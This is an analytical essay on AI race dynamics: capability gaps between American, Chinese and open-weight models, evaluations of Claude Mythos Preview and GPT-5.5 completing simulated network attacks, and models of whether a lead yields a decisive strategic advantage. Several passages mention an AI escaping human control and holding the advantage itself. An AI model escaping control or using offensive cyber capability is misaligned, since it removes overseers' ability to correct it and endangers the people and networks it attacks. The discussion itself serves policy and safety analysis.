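| $5.6 million | The main training of V3, the earlier DeepSeek model underlying R1: 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour |
| About a tenth | R1's training computation compared with o1's, using a speculative estimate for o1 |
| About a thirtieth | R1's cost compared with o1's, close to the ratio of the prices that users paid |

The first figure, which made the headlines, is neither what DeepSeek paid nor the cost of all its research. The second comes from Epoch AI, which warns that many claims about R1's cheapness were overstated. The third appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A ratio of prices is weak evidence of development costs, because OpenAI's price could include a large profit margin. Still, a tenfold saving in computation would be impressive, even for a follower that already knew what was possible.

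Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, as investors worried that AI companies would need fewer of its chips. Those companies went on to buy far more. DeepSeek's R1 also turned out to be less useful than its test results suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike the Chinese models of mid-2026, which can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic so much money.

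American commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", but the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also found that they were helping Chinese models spread quickly around the world. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, concluded that DeepSeek's efficiency did not come from engineering alone. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that explanation. But several other companies also produced reasoning models within months of o1, which suggests that the idea was not especially hard to reproduce once OpenAI had shown it worked.

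### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because it can find and exploit software flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected one.

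OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. On AISI's hardest isolated tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 also completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI could not have built such a model in 16 days, so it must have been making similar progress before it knew about Mythos. AISI explains hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If so, there was no secret for OpenAI to copy, and restricting access to Mythos could do little to stop OpenAI from catching up.

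Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a different conclusion in June. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them on exploiting flaws, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 about three. The 90% confidence intervals were wide: 3 to 13 months for Mythos and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5.

The disagreement arose partly because people used different versions of Mythos. Some evaluators had tested an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had received a stronger one. The tests were also too easy to separate the two models. On CyberGym, for example, Mythos scored 83% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% (Buntz, 2026, *How OpenAI’s recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic’s gated Claude Mythos*). Newer, harder tests showed a much larger gap.

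Mythos also did better in later tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large in Mythos's favour more than one time in ten. The stronger evidence is that the newer Mythos completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

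Mythos's lead is less clear in finding flaws than in exploiting them. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws as in an average month of 2025. But spending on the search had also risen, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. When Mythos examined curl, free software that is heavily checked, it found one minor flaw. So Anthropic led OpenAI by perhaps four months in exploiting flaws, and possibly not at all in finding them.

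Chinese developers needed longer, though how much longer again depends on the test. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind and might reach the level of Mythos by November 2026 or sooner. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, just over three months after the announcement of Mythos, and K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it averaged only 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of exploiting flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20.

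The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. That would make sense if American models refuse most hacking requests, because followers would have few answers to copy. But distillation probably doesn't fully explain why K3 is so good at other things. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that its results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

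### The gaps in 2026

The leading American companies are very close in capability. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156, and Meta's Muse Spark 155. At 14 points of progress a year, the whole range is less than three months, and the margin of error for each score is wider than the range. Fable 5.2 passed GPT-6 Astra by five points in November, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with a newer model the same month.

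Gaps between countries, and between closed and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), are longer. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap.

| Comparison | Test and period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models | Epoch Capabilities Index, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | CAISI's tests, April 2026 | 8 months |
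| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | Tests chosen by DeepSeek, April 2026 | 2 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models | Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models | AISI's hacking tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models | Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro come from CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. Followers generally do worse on unseen tests. *How far behind are open models* found open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. Private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle new work.

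It is hard to tell whether open-weight models are catching up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the gap in hacking ability had fallen to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On general ability, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months. The four-month figure is also uncertain. It corresponds to 8 points on the index, which would take nearly seven months to gain at 14 points a year. Progress comes in jumps, so the number of months depends heavily on which releases one compares.

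Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead over China at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3%. Percentages like these can shrink because a test is getting too easy. Suppose two models score 80 and 60 out of 100, and their successors score 98 and 95. The gap has fallen from 25% to 3%, but the follower could be as many months behind as before.

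The release of Kimi K3 shows how widely interpretations can differ. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best public American models at designing web pages and other visible parts of software. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought that in longer programming sessions it matched the best public models from the first three months of 2026, which would put it roughly four to six months behind. It was well behind in joint British and American tests of hacking ability. All three assessments could be right, because a company can catch up in one skill long before another.

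These figures also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The time to catch up matters more to a company deciding whether it can slow down, but it requires a forecast. Chip restrictions can make it much longer than the backward-looking gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese gap could grow to as much as nine months.

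### Leads inside companies

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they miss any that a company keeps to itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 48.6% on AISI's hardest isolated tasks, compared with 71.4% for OpenAI's. But Anthropic already had a restricted model that was about as good as OpenAI's, so the public scores overstated OpenAI's lead. On a test of ordinary programming, Buntz's comparison lists scores of 77.8% for the restricted model, 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5.

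The gap between public releases understates the leader's advantage if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does. Suppose an American company releases a model five months after finishing it. Four months later, a Chinese company releases a model that matches it, having finished that model one month earlier. The releases are four months apart, but the Chinese company finished its model eight months after the American company did. If both companies held their models back equally long, the two gaps would be the same.

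Unreleased models affect comparisons with Chinese companies more than comparisons among American ones. Chinese companies tend to release their best models quickly, whereas METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic alone. OpenAI and Google may also have some, so nobody outside these companies can say which of them is ahead. Keeping a model private also prevents rivals from distilling it, because they can't collect its answers.

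### If the breakthrough speeds up research

So far, rivals seem to have matched most advances within a year, and often within a few months. AISI warns against assuming that this will continue, and says its estimate of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. An advance that makes research itself faster would be a more fundamental reason to doubt that rivals will keep catching up this quickly.

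Suppose a new model doubles its developer's rate of progress, and a rival needs four months to copy it. In that time, the leader makes eight months of normal progress. The rival can now work at the same doubled speed, so it needs another four months to get to where the leader is now. It is still only four months behind in time, but the gap in capability is twice what it would have been after an ordinary advance. Whether the gap keeps growing depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

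Breakthroughs could also spread more slowly. A company might earn more by using a model for its own research than by selling it, and rivals then couldn't copy the model's answers and might not know it existed. Rivals can use AI to speed up their research too, including models they download for free. But Epoch AI points out that companies with more computing power can run more of the best AI systems as researchers, so their lead could grow even if their advantage in chips stays the same.

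## Whether a temporary lead could become permanent

If a developer's lead kept growing, it might eventually be able to stop anyone from catching up. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made famous the idea that such a lead could end in a decisive strategic advantage, or the power to dominate the world. In simplified form, his argument has four premises:

1. One group gets ahead of the others in AI.
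2. Its AI improves so quickly that it gains an overwhelming advantage before the others can catch up.
3. It can convert this advantage into military, economic or political power.
4. It uses that power to prevent anyone from challenging it.

Some group is always ahead, although the leading American companies are currently only months apart. According to Bostrom, whether the others would have time to catch up depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If that transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably complete it before any other group begins, whereas several groups will probably go through it together if it takes decades.

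A group that could dominate the world might also choose not to, or try and fail. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But the United States had only about ten bombs in 1946, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the American monopoly. It is therefore hard to tell how much the Americans held back by choice and how much their lead was too small to give them control. Restraint by governments would not help if people lost control of a superintelligent AI and the AI itself held the advantage.

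### Six months at different speeds

Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one always six months behind the other. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is 2^(6/12), or about 1.41, times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2^6, or 64, times as capable.

This calculation assumes that the follower has to reach each level by itself before it can speed up. If something speeds up both developers at once, such as a new method that everyone can read about, the leader stays 1.41 times as capable, and the follower needs less and less time to reach the leader's current level:

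| Doubling time | Capability gap if the lead stays at six months | Lead in time if the capability gap stays at 1.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.41 times | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 3 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 weeks |

The time horizons that METR measures are doubling about every 3.6 months, so a six-month lead currently means being able to complete tasks about three times as long. That is a real advantage, but nobody knows how much military strength it would provide.

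Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that even gradual progress could produce a decisive strategic advantage. He used "gradual" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that in the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world in technology could probably have conquered it. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common. He also expected the leader to keep its lead, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research.

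In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that the leader would probably keep its lead, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares the developers to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind, representing public discoveries, provides 90% of the acceleration and blows on both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds becomes much smaller. If most progress comes from public discoveries, keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration is about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead at the old speed.

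The correction makes a decisive advantage less likely under gradual progress but does not rule it out. Kokotajlo still thinks a short lead would be enough, and a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of the acceleration could probably get one. The 30% is a guess, but how much of a leader's acceleration stays private is the right thing to measure. If the leader's best models do most of its research and it doesn't release them, the six-month column of the table is the better guide. If rivals can use similar models, the gap will stay closer to 1.41.

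### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant by growing richer than everyone else combined, without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson explores this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Its growth rate may therefore rise as its economy gets bigger. Most economists do not expect such an acceleration.

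Suppose that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and that one bloc of countries has 60% of the world economy and grows at 6% a year at first, while the rest of the world has 40% and grows at 4%. The larger bloc's share of world output rises to 69% after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 93% after 16. The formula gives the bloc infinite output before year 17, so some physical limit would have to slow its growth before then.

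In this model, a country needs more than half of the world economy to outgrow everyone else, because the others can trade with one another and grow as a single bloc. The United States has about 25%, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%, with its output going from a third of everyone else's to nearly three times as much.

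No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. For example, the machines that make the most advanced chips come from a single Dutch company, ASML. But even if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third of its current level, a country that had produced more than half of the world's total would still do so, and at very high growth rates it could recover quickly.

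The spread of technology is a much bigger obstacle. AI would make mental work cheap, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by selling AI services abroad. If they sold to German factories making robots, for example, Germany would end up with the robots and much of the knowledge. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales and shrink its economy for a while. Davidson thinks a power-seeking group might do this after a coup, or an alliance of democracies might do it to outgrow authoritarian countries.

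In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo replied that copying would be too slow to matter. If the leader's technology improved 100 times faster than normal, it would make 50 years of ordinary progress in six months, while engineers elsewhere would still take months to work out how a new product was made. Davidson answered that those engineers would have AI too. The car example applies here as well, because Kokotajlo's 50-year figure assumes that the leader is accelerating mostly by itself, while Davidson expects more of the acceleration to reach everyone.

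A country that outgrew the rest might not stay ahead, because the others could catch up once it reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests it could make its lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output could keep that share by claiming 90% of the new resources.

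A single company would find it harder to make a temporary lead permanent. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of factories and robots, and nine months before its rivals catch up. If its physical capital doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. At one doubling a year, which is closer to what he expects soon after AGI, it would end with about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the nine months should start when the company's AI was much more advanced, which makes the scenario more plausible, but he would still bet against it.

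### A leader and a follower economy

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, modelled the competition between a leading economy and a follower. The model tracks how far apart they are in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, and then these forces take over:

| What widens the gap | What closes it |
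|---|---|
| Better AI helps to develop better AI | The follower copies or rediscovers the leader's methods |
| Using AI widely provides experience that improves it, and better AI gets used more widely | The leader runs out of new uses while the follower is still adopting AI |
| Extra income pays for more chips and data centres | The follower builds its own, and supply chains spread out |

At first, a hardware shortage keeps the leader from using AI as widely as it would like. But if the leader uses its extra income to buy hardware faster than the follower can, the shortage starts to protect its lead.

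A small difference in how strongly use and quality reinforce each other can decide whether the economies converge or diverge. Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that the gaps in quality and use would each close at a rate of 20% a year if they did not affect each other. Multiplying these two rates gives 0.04, the threshold for divergence. If wider use improves quality at a rate of 0.1 and better quality increases use at a rate of 0.3, their product is 0.03 and the economies converge. If the second rate is 0.5 instead, the product is 0.05 and the economies diverge, but slowly. On the model's logarithmic scale, the gaps eventually grow by about 2.4% a year and take nearly 30 years to double.

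Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen settings. However long the head start was, the economies converged in about a fifth of the runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the remaining runs the gap was still growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

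These percentages are shares of simulation runs, not probabilities of real outcomes. Sytsma let the feedback from better AI to better AI take any value from −0.3 to 0.5 with equal likelihood, so progress was self-reinforcing from the start in about 62.5% of runs. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. About 78% of the self-reinforcing runs ended in such a gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the others. The simulations are good evidence that extreme dominance depends mainly on this loop, but they can't show how likely the loop is. The highest value, 0.5, comes from assuming that only the leader has automated AI research and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up, a fraction nobody has measured, never reaches the follower.

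The follower also has less time to respond if AI progress is self-reinforcing. Sytsma tested a package of measures to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and research, starting once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of cases where AI progress was not self-reinforcing, but in only 6% of cases where it was.

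The model assumes that AI can replace all human labour and that nobody loses control of it. It also leaves out war, so a hundredfold gap in income would not by itself amount to world domination.

### Factories and nuclear weapons

Sceptics doubt that a lead in AI would turn quickly into military power. *Against racing to AGI* draws on research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on how earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, changed warfare. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and these take time to build and learn to use. In 1944, Germany's Messerschmitt Me 262 became the first jet fighter to see regular combat. Germany built more than 1,400 of them, but shortages of fuel, engines and trained pilots kept most of them out of the fighting.

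Slow production is a problem for the defender too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which has been under construction since 2020 and should be finished in 2031. If AI found a way to defeat such a submarine, its owner might need a decade to replace it. The attacker would also have to build whatever the new method required, unless the attack used only software. A cyberattack on military communications is therefore probably the quickest way to turn a lead in AI into power.

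Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle, because they let a much weaker country threaten unbearable damage. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, replying to Davidson, pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but answered that a country so far ahead in technology would probably find a way to disarm its rivals eventually. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who goes further and expects the advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

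To disarm a nuclear rival, a country would have to destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications needed to launch them, or shoot down the missiles. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained why submarines are hard to find. Radar barely works under water, the oceans are huge and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the other side could use decoys and jamming. Submarfleets can still be vulnerable for a time, as the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War.

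An attack also has to be almost perfect. If a rival has 12 missile submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 54% chance of destroying all 12. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Rodriguez, summarising the interview, concluded that even a 95% effective first strike would not change the stakes.

No government could rehearse such an attack in full, so it would have to trust its AI's estimate. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A government might not even know when it had superintelligence, since people may recognise it only gradually, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. These doubts make an attack less likely, but they would be weaker if AI progress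 accelerated very fast, because rivals would have little time to develop countermeasures. They would also do little to deter an AI that had escaped human control and was willing to take the risk.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman grant the main assumptions behind a race to superintelligence. They suppose that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

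The first is war. If superintelligence could let the leader disarm every rival, a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but then they would not be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but they would then be so close behind that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

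*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also warns that rivals might accept a risk of nuclear war to protect their independence. But history suggests that they would be reluctant. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but no country has made a similar attack on a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival might expect to keep a cyberattack or a conventional strike limited. Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis, so the danger exists whether or not superintelligence could really defeat nuclear weapons. War is a serious risk of racing, though probably not the usual result. China is now only months behind on most measures, so it has more reason to keep competing than to attack.

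Their second reason is that a system able to defeat every army in the world would be catastrophic if it escaped control, whoever had built it. Katzke and Futerman also think such a system would be more likely to escape. They expect a decisive advantage to come only from extremely rapid progress, because rivals would notice gradual progress and either copy the technology or intervene. Such rapid progress would leave little time to develop new safety methods.

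The point about severity follows directly from the assumption. The point about likelihood is weaker, because an economy could gain a decisive advantage over a decade or more, which would leave more time for safety work. But in Sytsma's simulations, most of the extreme gaps came from self-reinforcing AI progress, and the slower routes rarely produced one. The fast route is also the reason Aschenbrenner and others give for hurrying.

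Katzke and Futerman's third reason is that winning could destroy democracy in the winning country. The few people who control a system capable of defeating foreign armies could also use it against their own government, and a rushed, secret project would leave little time to create checks on them. This is a strong objection to racing to defend democracy. A government could reduce the danger by dividing control of the system among several institutions, or by training it to refuse illegal orders, but both would take time. An American might also prefer a risk of dictatorship at home to near-certain domination by a foreign one, so this reason makes winning less attractive but doesn't make losing acceptable.

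Together, the three dangers do not justify holding back unconditionally. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it builds. Holding back becomes the better choice only if the chance of China building superintelligence falls below 10%.

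This is why they describe the situation as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, read the way their argument requires, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country then does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. But this threshold is low mostly because they assume that winning alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, the chance would have to be better than even. Governments that doubt the three dangers will put the value of winning closer to 9 and will need much more reassurance before they slow down.

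## How leaders and followers act once one pulls ahead

Whether a breakthrough makes a race safer depends on who makes it and how large it is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to 100%. If enmity is 1, a breakthrough that widens the lead from 0.1 to 0.6 raises the leader's safety from 10% to 60%. If the follower gains 0.1 instead, the teams are level and neither takes any precautions.

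A follower that gains much more than it needs to catch up becomes a leader with a comfortable lead of its own. This table gives the leading team's safety before and after one team gains 0.5, with enmity still at 1:

| Lead before | Safety before | If the leader gains 0.5 | If the follower gains 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

When the teams start almost level, a large breakthrough makes the race safer whichever team makes it. A breakthrough is most dangerous when it is just big enough to bring the follower level with the leader.

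These figures assume that both teams know about the breakthrough. If each team knows only its own capability, a team in a two-team race with enmity of 1 sets its safety at half its capability. A secret breakthrough that raises a team's capability from 1 to 1.5 therefore raises its safety from 50% to 75%, while its rival's safety stays the same. In this model, a breakthrough that stays secret never makes the race more dangerous.

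However, the model does not account for the passage of time. Rivals have matched most AI advances within a year, so a leader that becomes more careful after a breakthrough may have only a few months before the pressure returns. The breakthrough's effect also depends on what the follower does in those months. Economists have studied this question in patent races since the 1980s.

### When a follower gives up

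In a patent race, the first company to complete an invention gets the exclusive right to it and the others get nothing. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed in 1983 that the follower's behaviour depends on whether it has a way to leap ahead. Suppose two companies each need a year to complete the same invention, and one starts a day earlier. Each can see the other's progress and match any increase in effort. The follower would finish a day late and get nothing for a year of work, so it gives up immediately. The leader then has no rival and can work as slowly as it likes.

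A follower has reason to continue if it can overtake before the leader responds. It might do so by speeding up in secret, or by making a lucky discovery. To see how luck matters, suppose that each step of a project takes a company ten months on average, but could take much more or less. The prize is 100, and research costs each company 2 a month until somebody wins. The leader needs one more step:

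| Steps the follower needs | Follower's chance of winning | Average time until somebody wins | Follower's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 months | 40 |
| 2 | 25% | 7.5 months | 10 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8.75 months | −5 |

A follower that is one step behind the leader should keep going, but one that is two steps behind should give up. In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers analysed races of this kind, letting the companies choose how hard to work. They found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows. A breakthrough that opens a wide gap should therefore make a race less intense, much as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

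AI companies have more reason to continue than companies in a patent race, because second place is still worth something. If coming second paid 20 in the example, the follower in the bottom row could expect to gain 12.5 instead of losing 5. AI followers can also copy much of what the leader has done. Since the leading companies keep some of their best models private, a follower can't be sure how far behind it is. Only an enormous breakthrough would make OpenAI or Google drop out.

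A company in a patent race can only choose how much to spend. An AI developer that falls behind can also take more risk.

### When a follower gambles

The Soviet Moon programme first gambled and then gave up. By the late 1960s it was short of time and money, and its engineers never test-fired the complete first stage of their N1 Moon rocket on the ground. All four launches failed. The second, in July 1969, destroyed the launch pad less than two weeks before Apollo 11 set off for the Moon. The Soviet Union turned to space stations and abandoned the N1 in 1974.

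Those failures mainly harmed the Soviet Union itself. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when states would take similar gambles with a technology that could harm everyone. In its model, two states gradually learn how the technology works. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster. A state that has mastered the technology can deploy it without risk. Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −e if it loses, where e is enmity.

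A simplified version of the follower's choice shows why it might gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance of losing anyway. Let winning be worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −e, where e is enmity. Waiting is then worth −e and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.7e, so the follower should deploy if enmity is above one third. If a less capable follower had only a 5% chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, enmity would have to be above two thirds.

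If the follower caught up, it would understand the same version of the technology better. Its chance of causing a disaster might fall from 10% to 1%, and it could wait to deploy. As *Safety Not Guaranteed* shows, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader if enmity is high and the follower has a reasonable chance of winning by cutting corners on safety. Under those conditions, the leader may also take more risks, because a quick victory would prevent the follower from causing a disaster. If enmity is moderate or the follower is too weak to win, the follower waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. At very low enmity, neither state deploys until it can do so safely.

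The two models give different results for close races because they make different assumptions about safety knowledge. A team that becomes more capable also learns more about preventing disasters in Stafford and colleagues' model, but not in Armstrong and colleagues'. Either assumption could be right for AI, depending on how the follower catches up. A company that reproduces an advance through its own research will probably learn something about its dangers, but one that steals an AI model, or trains its own on the answers of a rival's, could gain the same ability without learning much about them.

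If Stafford and colleagues are right, the most dangerous breakthrough leaves a hostile rival behind but still able to win. A larger breakthrough could be safer because the rival would have no gamble worth taking. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better than having other countries help one side pull further ahead or the other catch up, since higher enmity never makes the race safer in their model.

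They also find that a safety breakthrough can backfire. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and a state is deciding whether to deploy its most powerful version. If each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, both states deploy at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the follower waits, and above 20% the leader waits as well. A discovery that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the follower would stop waiting. Once both states are deploying at every stage, further safety improvements do reduce the danger.

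### A race in the laboratory

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave when they fall behind, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them up, and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also earned more points immediately. A player who chose it against a rival who chose the safe one earned 2.4 points, while the rival earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

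Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared it. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The chance of this setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe. The maximum was 60% for some pairs and 90% for others. Domingos and Han later added a group with a maximum of 10%.

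The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to make fewer unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and players' choices in a separate gambling task to be linked to how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players chose the unsafe move 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choices in the gambling task did not predict how often they did so.

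The rules may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe can each expect 59 points. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe move in nine creates a risk of only 10%, so the player can expect 99 points. Players therefore had a strong incentive to get slightly ahead at every level of risk.

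In the 10% group, players made unsafe moves 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% group was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in the fuller analysis that accounted for the course of the race. The groups also differed in other ways. Domingos and Han recruited the 10% group later, after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

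After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players responded to their rivals. If a player had just made a safe move, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 65%. If there were no real link, one this strong would appear by chance about twice in a thousand tests (p = 0.002). The effect was about half as large and less certain (p = 0.057) in a different analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start.

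The paper's title is based on the less certain of its two findings, the effect of falling behind. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. The result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The effect also depended on the player's own last move. In a simpler version that ignored this dependence, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe.

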